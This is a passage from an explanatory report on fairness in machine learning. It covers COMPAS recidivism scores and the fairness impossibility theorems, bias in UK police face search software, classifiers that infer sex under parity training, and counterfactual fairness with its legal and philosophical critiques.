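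They also modelled violent reoffending with the Broward data, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. The model ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, so poor information about Black defendants cannot explain their higher false positive rate. When the researchers deliberately made Black defendants' scores less informative, their false positive rate fell, and it matched the white rate once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, which is barely better than guessing.

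Their alternative is to detain everyone above the same level of risk, such as 25%, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalising the false positive rates as efficiently as possible would need a cut-off of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument works only in this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then be jailed while a Black defendant with a 30% risk was released. The researchers argue that this could also harm Black communities, because most violent crime happens between people who know each other. In an expanded version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that formal fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, which roughly means that another policy would do better on every goal.

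All of this assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, but courts have only arrests to base them on. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of people in two groups reoffend, but police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The measured error rates will also be wrong, since a high-scoring reoffender whom the police never caught counts as a false positive. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less distorted.

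Demographic parity's formula doesn't include the outcome, so biased arrest data doesn't affect it, but it also ignores any real difference in reoffending rates. If the true rates were 50% and 30% and a court detained 400 out of 1,000 people in each group, even perfect predictions would leave 100 future reoffenders free in the first group and 100 people who would not reoffend in jail in the second. Chouldechova finds the criterion hard to justify for reoffending and better suited to hiring or admissions.

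Much of the disagreement is about which people ought to be treated alike. A single cut-off treats people with the same estimated risk alike, and that estimate is all a judge has when deciding. Equalised odds compares people by what they later did, which is closer to what they deserve but unknown at the time of the decision. The case for a single cut-off therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are, and it is much weaker where police watch one group more closely.

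The right fairness criterion also depends on how the score is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. This seems sensible, although a detention score also needs calibration so that the judge can interpret it.

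### When approximate equality is enough

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people would insist on. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants alone could bring nearly all the COMPAS numbers to within five percentage points of equality. The hypothetical values in the last column below satisfy the identity at ProPublica's base rates, but COMPAS might not be able to produce them exactly.

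| | White defendants | Black defendants | Black defendants, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% | 28.3% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| PPV | 59.1% | 63.0% | 64.0% |

All three gaps would now be under five points, but the score would miss more than half of Black reoffenders instead of 28%, and the court would have to apply different cut-offs by race.

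Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of compromise systematically in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They found that allowing a small margin of error makes many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV possible, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets in which the practical trade-off was often smaller than the theorems implied. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score which nearly meets their conditions must be nearly perfect or have nearly equal base rates. These results are compatible because the theorem becomes restrictive as the margin shrinks towards zero, but may allow much more at a margin of five points.

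Bell and colleagues also found that the criteria can be easier to reconcile when a program selects fewer people, as when only a few loans are available. The worked example shows one reason. If the program finds only 20% of reoffenders in each group, still with a PPV of 0.7, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 3.7%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 5, so it would pass. But the ratio of the two rates is still 2.3, and a person in the 50% group who won't reoffend might fairly object to measuring the gap in points.

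Other researchers change the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reviews a proposal by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar to calibrate the scores and equalise error rates only in the decisions based on them, which is possible under certain conditions. It also describes a 2020 model by Jung and others, in which people decide whether to break the law partly in response to the rule. In this model, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates if the evidence about individuals has the same distribution in every group, which would not be the case in the policing example above.

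### A neural network trained on court records

Because COMPAS was secret, its critics couldn't change a defendant's race and see how the score changed. Rosen and Culotta (2026) ran this test on their own network in *From Arraignment to Resolution*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 2,533 criminal cases from one US city. It takes the record of a case so far, including the clerk's notes, the charges and the defendant's race, sex and age, and predicts which of 20 events, such as the setting of bail, a guilty plea or a jail sentence, will happen at the next hearing.

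The researchers then changed one input at a time and kept the rest fixed. Changing the number of prior cases moved the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race. The network thus relies weakly on recorded race, although race still had more than a quarter of the effect of prior cases. All three averages are small, possibly because they include many events that a given input hardly affects. The network predicted that Black defendants were more likely to get a public defender and to have a finding of probable cause (enough evidence for the case to go ahead).

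Two other checks also indicate that the clerk's notes matter most. Removing the notes lowered the network's F1 score, a combined measure of missed events and false alarms, from 0.572 to 0.534, while removing race, sex and age lowered it only to 0.568. Integrated gradients also gave the notes the most credit, but the notes are encoded as a long list of numbers and prior cases as a single number, so the raw credits are not directly comparable.

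The swap changes only the recorded race, so the notes, charges and prior cases could still act as proxies for it. Rosen and Culotta did not compare error rates between groups, and they say their result doesn't establish equal performance. Nobody yet knows how this network would do by the standard ProPublica applied to COMPAS. Anyone who tested this would face the incompatibility between fairness criteria separately for each of the 20 events whose base rate differs by race.

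Most of the events are also decisions by courts and lawyers, whereas COMPAS tries to predict what defendants will do. As with Amazon's hiring tool, perfect predictions would therefore satisfy equalised odds even if the decisions were biased. Rosen and Culotta intend the network for people who monitor courts, and they warn against using it to decide cases. If a prediction changes with race, monitors have a reason to look more closely at the court.

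## Police face search: one threshold, unequal false matches

Police face search applies one threshold to everyone, as courts do with COMPAS scores, but the score measures how alike two photographs are. The police have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera, and want to know whether that person is in their database of arrest photographs. Unlike the gender classifiers in *Gender Shades*, which chose between two labels, a face search has no fixed labels, and most of the people in the database never appeared in the network's training data.

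### How a search works

A network turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, calls a numerical template. Training moves the vectors of two photographs of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. A program then compares the vector of the unknown face, called the probe, with the vector of every face in the database. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

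s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program returns the faces that score above the threshold, with the most similar first.

Two rates measure how well face search works. Among searches for people who are in the database, the true positive identification rate is the share that return the right person. Among searches for people who are not in the database, the false positive identification rate is the share that return anyone.

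Every face in the database is another chance of a false match. If an unrelated face scores above the threshold with probability q, and the scores are independent, a search of N faces returns at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose the similarity scores for unrelated faces average 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. Scores for two photographs of the same person average 0.90 in either group, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The system compares each probe photograph with 10,000 faces from the person's own group.

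| Threshold | False match, group A | False match, group B | Right person found, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.3% | 27% | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.29% | 3.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.02% | 0.29% | 84% |

At a threshold of 0.75, a false match is eight times as likely in group B, although the average scores differ by only 0.05. Only the highest scores in each group pass the threshold, and a small shift in the average greatly changes how many do. Raising the threshold to 0.85 nearly eliminates false matches in both groups, but the search then misses 16% of the people it should find.

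### The test of the UK police database

UK police forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searches use version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. In December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

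The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 who described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black and 168 as white. It searched for them among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 for each combination of gender and the three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the database held no other photograph of the volunteer. In the remaining 3,513 it did, and with no threshold the right person came first in all but three.

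The table gives the true positive rate for everyone, then the false positive rates by group.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
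| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the gap between white people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and so is the gap between Black women and Black men. The size of the gap between white people and the other groups is much less certain. The white rate has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, which is as large as the rate, as would happen if only one white volunteer had any false matches. News reports and politicians have repeated that false matches are about 100 times as common for some groups as for white people, but one more such volunteer could have halved that ratio. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points and probably lies between 5% and 15%.

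These rates also don't carry over directly to real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so each probe has more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

### Who ends up on the list

A false match mostly affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe, so who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the probes had the same demographic mix as UK arrest figures. The middle column below is calculated from those figures.

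| Group | Share of probes | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women have the highest false positive rate, but Asian men make up a larger share of the people wrongly put forward, because police arrest far more Asian men than Black women. The shares in real searches would differ, since the test database held equal numbers of people from all six groups.

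### Measures that disagree

Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, who found that no single fairness measure can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. In the Cognitec results, for example, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 makes the system fairer as judged by the ratio of the Black false positive rate to the white rate, which falls from more than 100 to 4.4. But the system becomes much less fair as judged by the difference between the two rates, which grows from 5.5 percentage points to 39.

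A threshold of 0.90 gives a perfect result on both measures, because nobody gets a false match. But the search then finds 97.9% of the Asian people it should find, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. Unlike the theorems about COMPAS, these results don't show that the measures can never agree, and a system without errors would satisfy all of them. For a system that makes errors, the rates themselves are more informative than any single summary. Someone who saw only the ratio might choose a threshold of 0.70, where half the searches for Black people return a false match.

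The same problem affects the best-known figures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests commercial products. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in September 2026 in NIST's tests of one-to-one matching, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, says false positives in NIST's tests can differ tenfold or a hundredfold between groups. Another CaraComp post, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), cites a larger ratio from the Federation of American Scientists. With the product that ranked first in March 2025, West African women over 65 were 358 times as likely to get a false positive as Eastern European men aged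 35 to 50. That figure compares two groups far apart in age, sex and origin, and without the underlying rates it doesn't show how often either group is misidentified.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

The police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which it said significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

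A potential match is any face that scores above the threshold, whether or not it is the right person, so the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. The loss could be much greater with blurred camera stills, because blur lowers the scores of true matches too. Deciding whether the higher threshold was worthwhile would require knowing how many of the lost matches were correct.

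The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. But the Home Office says the setting in use finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's results, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the groups differ most. The Home Office says these differences arise "in a limited set of circumstances".

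### Do human checks solve the problem?

The government's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. A trained user and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, treat it as intelligence rather than evidence, and find other evidence before acting. These checks surely remove many false matches, but the laboratory tested only the software, so it did not measure whether they do so equally well for every group. People may also find the wrong candidates hard to reject, because the software picked them for their resemblance to the probe image.

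The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the system, and the inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the result. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% recorded before the threshold went up, if the police council counted matches in the same way.

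As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match. The APCC, the association of police and crime commissioners, attributed the absence of known harm to luck. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a March letter to the Home Secretary, cites allegations that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors, including one case after the laboratory's report.

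The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias despite regular contact. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

### The replacement

Cognitec responded that the police were using old software. It said that the current version is 5.9 and that upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose a product from another company, Idemia, and the laboratory tested it on the same photographs.

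The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results for Idemia's software, which uses a different scoring scale. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

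The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new software as "without bias". The test showed only that the software made no errors at certain settings on good photographs. Blurred probes would lower the scores of true matches and a larger database would raise the highest scores of false ones, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could close in real use. Police would then again have to choose between more leads and fewer false matches. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether forces would have to keep to the settings without significant bias.

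The Home Office had expected the new software to be in operation in 2026, but in November it said that forces could start rolling it out in 2027. The government also plans a law requiring independent bias tests, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force using the technology. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a particular use is acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

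### What causes the difference?

All these tests show a disparity, and none shows which features cause it, because nobody edited the faces one feature at a time.

Skin tone alone cannot easily explain why Cognitec's software gave false matches in 9.9% of searches for Black women but 0.4% of searches for Black men. Poor photographs alone do not explain the disparity either, because Idemia's software had much smaller differences between groups on the same pictures. At a threshold where Idemia's overall false positive rate was 2.0%, close to Cognitec's 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80, its rate was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for white people. The disparity therefore depends heavily on the software, perhaps on the faces used to train it.

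Age may also contribute. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's false positive rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over, but the laboratory did not break down the ethnic groups by age. Hair may contribute too. Bhatta and colleagues found that differences in how much hair covers the face explained much of the gender gap in a related task. Separating these causes would require searches with edited or synthetic faces, similar to the synthetic pairs earlier researchers used to test three research models.

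## Should a corrected classifier ignore race and sex or use them?

Developers sometimes train a network to give men and women the same share of positive answers, without telling it anyone's sex once it is in use. The network could meet that target by ignoring everything in a picture that indicates sex, or by inferring each person's sex and applying different cut-offs to men and women. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that face classifiers do the second, and argued that US law may forbid it.

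### Networks that became fairer and less blind

The team trained image networks on CelebA to meet this target, demographic parity, by adding a penalty to the usual loss,

λ · (average score for men − average score for women)²,

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the network to close the gap. They chose nine of CelebA's labels, including "smiling", "young" and "male", and paired each label with each of the others as the protected attribute, which gave 72 pairs. For every pair they trained networks at twelve settings of λ, then fitted a linear probe to each network's last layer to predict the protected attribute.

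The probe did better as λ grew in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. It should have done worse if the networks were becoming blind. For networks that label faces "attractive", the probe's accuracy on sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. The same tendency appeared for race and gender on FairFace.

Encoding sex is not the same as relying on it, so the team built a comparison network that uses sex openly. It has two outputs, called heads. One head, f, scores the label. The other, g, predicts sex, with values close to 1 for men and 0 for women. The final score is

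F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

and the network answers "yes" when F is above zero. Suppose a₁ is 1.5 and a₂ is −0.7. Men then need an f above −0.8 and women need an f above 0.7, so a man and a woman who both score 0.2 get different answers.

With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this network closely copied the answers of the "attractive" networks trained for parity. The copies disagreed with the originals about as often as two parity-trained networks disagree when they start from different random weights. The team then replaced g for each person with the typical value for the other sex. This changed about 30% of the answers in copies of the most strongly corrected networks, whereas retraining alone changes about 7%. It changed few answers for "smiling", where the correction had only narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10.

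The 30% was measured on the copy. Nobody edited the faces and reran the parity-trained networks, so this is weaker evidence of reliance than a counterfactual test would be. Still, the results from the probe and the copy agree, and theory also gives a reason to expect them. Lohaus and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Lipton and others that, among all classifiers within a given limit on demographic disparity, the most accurate one uses separate thresholds for each group. Identifying each person's group therefore helps a network meet the limit with less loss of accuracy.

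The chest X-ray networks showed the opposite pattern, but the gaps there were in error rates, and some of the training methods deliberately hid the patient's group. Lohaus and colleagues did not test such methods, but they expect them to behave differently and usually to reduce accuracy more.

### Is this disparate treatment?

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their race or sex) from disparate impact (harming one group disproportionately through a rule that looks neutral). A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on discrimination at work, bans using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group.

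Lohaus and colleagues argue that this ban also bears on ordinary parity training. An employer who guesses applicants' sex from photographs and treats them differently based on that guess is treating them differently by sex, even if nobody entered their sex as data. The two-headed network does this by design. Courts also accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as proof that similarly situated employees of another group were systematically treated better. If a parity-trained network makes nearly the same decisions as the two-headed one, the same evidence counts against it.

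An employer's best defence would be to argue that two people with the same score f are not similarly situated. If f came from biased past decisions, equal scores may not mean equal merit. This defence seems reasonable for a model like Amazon's CV tool, but it would be hard to use for a test that measures performance directly.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the problem extends. Lohaus and colleagues describe the view of Kroll and others that building non-discrimination into a system's design is safer than adjusting its scores afterwards. Bent argues that any use of racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a position between these two. They think the answer depends on the particular system and data, and that Congress should change the law to explicitly allow such corrections.

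### Blindness during training

The obvious way to avoid disparate treatment is to withhold race and sex from the classifier, which researchers call fairness through blindness or unawareness. Earlier cases showed that a classifier can still rely on them through proxies. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) uses a small loan model to show how training shifts weight onto a proxy.

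Suppose biased clerks set interest rates by the rule

rate = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z encodes race, with positive values for white applicants. The clerks pay no attention to the postcode, x₂, but it has a correlation r with race. A model trained on these decisions without z learns

rate = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

if all the variables have the same spread and salary is unrelated to race and postcode. With r = 0.6, an applicant from a poor district (x₂ = −1) pays 0.6 points more, although the clerks never used the postcode. Withholding race has turned direct discrimination into redlining.

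Grabowicz and colleagues propose using race during training and removing it afterwards. A model trained with z learns the clerks' actual rule and puts no weight on the postcode. Averaging its predictions over the different values of z then leaves β₀ − x₁. The resulting model depends less on race than the blind one does, but developers must collect data on race to build it. The method assumes that salary is a legitimate basis for the rate. If discrimination had also lowered some applicants' salaries, the corrected model's rates would still reflect that effect.

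### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that does take such earlier effects into account. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. Formally, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

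for every answer y and every other group a′. A is the person's actual group and X is whatever else the record contains. U stands for background factors that nobody recorded and that nothing in the record causes. The subscript A←a′ means "with the group set to a′". Both sides describe the same person, which is the difference from equalised odds and demographic parity.

Their main example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race like red cars more but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The causal diagram is

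race → liking for red cars ← aggressiveness → accidents.

Let A be 1 for one race and −1 for the other, with equal numbers of each. Let aggressiveness U have mean 0 and variance 1, let liking for red be X = A + U, and let accident costs be Y = 2U. The insurer sees only A and X.

Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 3. The calculation first infers the background factor from this record, U = 3 − 1 = 2. It then sets A to −1, keeps U at 2 and recomputes X, which falls to 1. Finally, it compares the predictions for the original and changed records.

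| | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Race, A | 1 | −1 |
| Aggressiveness, U | 2 | 2 |
| Liking for red cars, X | 3 | 1 |
| Best linear prediction from X alone | 3 | 1 |
| Best linear prediction from X and A (2X − 2A) | 4 | 4 |

The blind predictor charges this driver more for belonging to a race whose members tend to prefer red cars. The predictor that uses race is both counterfactually fair and exactly right, because subtracting 2A cancels the effect of race on X. This result depends on the causal diagram. If race affected whether people lived in a certain district, and living there led to more arrests, an ordinary regression of arrests on race and district would not be counterfactually fair.

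Under this kind of fairness, two people with identical records can get different predictions. Another driver with X = 3 but A = −1 would get a prediction of 8, because in this model only a very aggressive driver of that race likes red cars so much. Applied to an employment test, this adjustment would closely resemble the different cut-offs that Title VII forbids.

Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affect both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, so they subtracted the average effect of race and sex from each and used only the remainder. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, exam scores and earlier grades, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. First-year grades may themselves be biased, so some of the lost accuracy may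 have come from predicting that bias.

### The objection from social facts

Many lawyers find the counterfactual idea natural. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, drew support from a US employment case whose central question was whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same (Phenomenal World, 2019). *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that this is the wrong question, and *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to causal diagrams.

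Their argument begins with the assumptions behind a diagram. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that the two are separate things and that each arrow is a separate mechanism. One arrow can then be changed while the rest stay the same, an assumption called modularity. The calculation in the table above depends on modularity because it changes race and keeps the other equations.

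They argue that modularity fails when the supposed effects of a cause are part of what the cause is. In their example, belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass help make Catholicism what it is, rather than being later effects of some separate property of being Catholic. A diagram that replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday service at a temple for all Catholics and kept every other arrow unchanged would no longer describe the same religion.

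They then argue that race and sex are categories of this kind, using a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would call it discrimination in the sense that matters for race, because earlobes have no social meaning. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers paid them less, the rejection would be discrimination in that sense. So the patterns that a diagram shows as effects of sex, such as who applies to which department, are part of what makes sex a category worth protecting.

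If this is right, removing those patterns leaves a bodily trait with no more significance than an earlobe, so it does not isolate an effect of sex. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no counterfactual comparison can establish discrimination by itself. Showing discrimination also requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of how people in it ought to be treated.

The step from society to the individual looks like the weakest one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that it is easy to imagine a single Catholic who never goes to Mass, and their objection is to changes to the category as a whole. An auditor of a hiring tool usually wants to change one applicant, keep all the social meanings of race in place, and find out what happens to that applicant because of them. That comparison is still ambiguous, though. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and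 Group Fairness* illustrates this with Bob, a Black defendant. If Bob had been white, would only his parents have been white, or his grandparents too? Would he have grown up in the same neighbourhood? Each version gives him a different record, and nothing in the data can show which one is right.

### Perceived race and permitted paths

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by treating "changing race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Putting a different name on a job application, for instance, changes how an employer perceives the applicant's race. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, more bluntly rejects the inference that, because race is made up of many things, it has no causal role. That answers people who say race is too complicated to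 manipulate, but not Kohler-Hausmann, who says explicitly that the practical difficulty of manipulating race is not the problem.

Studying perceived race instead of race does more to answer the objection. An audit that changes a name or photograph needs no theory of what race is, and it suits a classifier especially well because a program receives only the input. The objection then applies to how people describe the result. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, and that such studies could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court. A null result from swapping names would be poor grounds for dismissing a claim, since names are only one signal of race or sex.

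Another reply is to separate acceptable effects of race or sex from unacceptable ones. The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were accepted. The gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Path-specific counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues describe in an appendix, lets the analyst treat the path from sex to admission through choice of department as fair. The analyst then changes a woman's sex, keeps her choice of department the same, and checks whether the prediction changes.

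The method at least makes people say openly whether that path is fair, which is the moral question Kohler-Hausmann wanted them to argue about. A second essay in Phenomenal World grants that the approach might in theory meet her challenge, but points out that it still treats race as something that can be switched on and off at the top of a diagram. The method also requires a correct diagram, which is very hard for social science to provide, as the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) argues. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that if nothing limits how much influence may pass along a path declared fair, a bank could declare the path through postcodes fair and go on redlining.

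### Does it reduce to demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same criterion. That would make counterfactual fairness much easier to apply, because demographic parity needs no causal diagram.

One half of the argument holds under common assumptions. Suppose the background factors U are independent of race, and the predictor gives each person the same answer whichever race the calculation assigns. Its answers then depend only on U, which has the same distribution in every race, so all races get positive answers at the same rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for sex in the Berkeley case, provided no hidden factor affects both sex and the other variables. A process that treated men and women alike within every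 department would then count as unfair under the basic form of counterfactual fairness, which is one reason to use the path-specific form.

For the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter start from any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They define its output as the person's hidden background factor u and have the final predictor return u. In this model, changing a person's race does not change u, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

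Silva objects that giving a computed number the name of a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is a predictor that measures how far people are above or below the average of their own group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's average and standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Now take a woman who scores two standard deviations above the average for women, and ask where she would have stood among men had she been a man. That depends on ρ, the correlation between the score each person would get as a woman and the score the same person would get as a man. Her expected position among men is 2ρ. With ρ = 0.5 it is one standard deviation above the men's average, and the prediction has changed. Only if ρ = 1 does everyone keep their place. Nobody can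 measure ρ, because nobody takes the test as both.

Silva seems to be right. Rosenblatt and Witter cite an earlier result that, once the causal model is fixed, a predictor with demographic parity may fail counterfactual fairness, and they say their own theorem applies when the analyst can choose the model. An analyst with that freedom can make almost any predictor with demographic parity look counterfactually fair. Their result is still useful in practice because, under the independence assumption, a predictor that fails demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair in the basic sense, and anyone with group labels can check for parity.

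Anthis and Veitch's *Causal Context* paper connects the criteria in a more useful way. It assumes that neither the protected attribute nor the label affects the other, so that their association comes from how the data arose, and that no two effects happen to cancel. Counterfactual fairness then matches a different group criterion in each of these situations:

| How the association arose | Example | Matching criterion |
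|---|---|---|
| Errors in measuring the label | Police record more of one race's crimes, though offending is equal | Demographic parity |
| Selection that depends on the label | Patients with a disease, and richer patients, are likelier to have lab tests | Equalised odds |
| Selection that depends on the predictors | A bank has data only on customers with certain finances and backgrounds | Calibration |

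For COMPAS, this means that part of the dispute over criteria is a factual disagreement about policing and offending. It doesn't settle that disagreement, and real data may have all three problems at once. The link can also fail with photographs. For example, hair classifiers stopped reacting to edited faces, but the gap in their error rates remained.

### Equality by making some people worse off

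A correction can satisfy an equality criterion without helping anyone. Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. If its developers lower the first group's detection rate to 70%, the true positive rates match, but the program misses 20 more of every 100 patients with cancer in the first group and detects no more in the second.

Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that many fairness methods do it by default, because their formulas count a smaller gap as an improvement however it was achieved. They propose requiring a minimum rate in every group instead, say 85%. A developer would then have to improve the program for the second group, by collecting better data or accepting more false alarms there.

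The argument is strongest in medicine, where detecting one patient's cancer takes nothing from another patient. It is weaker in hiring, because when a hundred people apply for one job, ranking some candidates higher means ranking others lower, even with a minimum rate. A minimum rate also leaves the legal problem in place if the quickest way to reach it is to set a separate threshold for each group.

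Silva considers a loan applicant whose business is more likely to fail because customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score would ignore the effect of that prejudice, but the prejudice would still hurt the business and could leave the owner in debt. He suggests that institutions should bear more of the cost of such failures, which a developer can't arrange by changing the score.

### When the right answer differs by group

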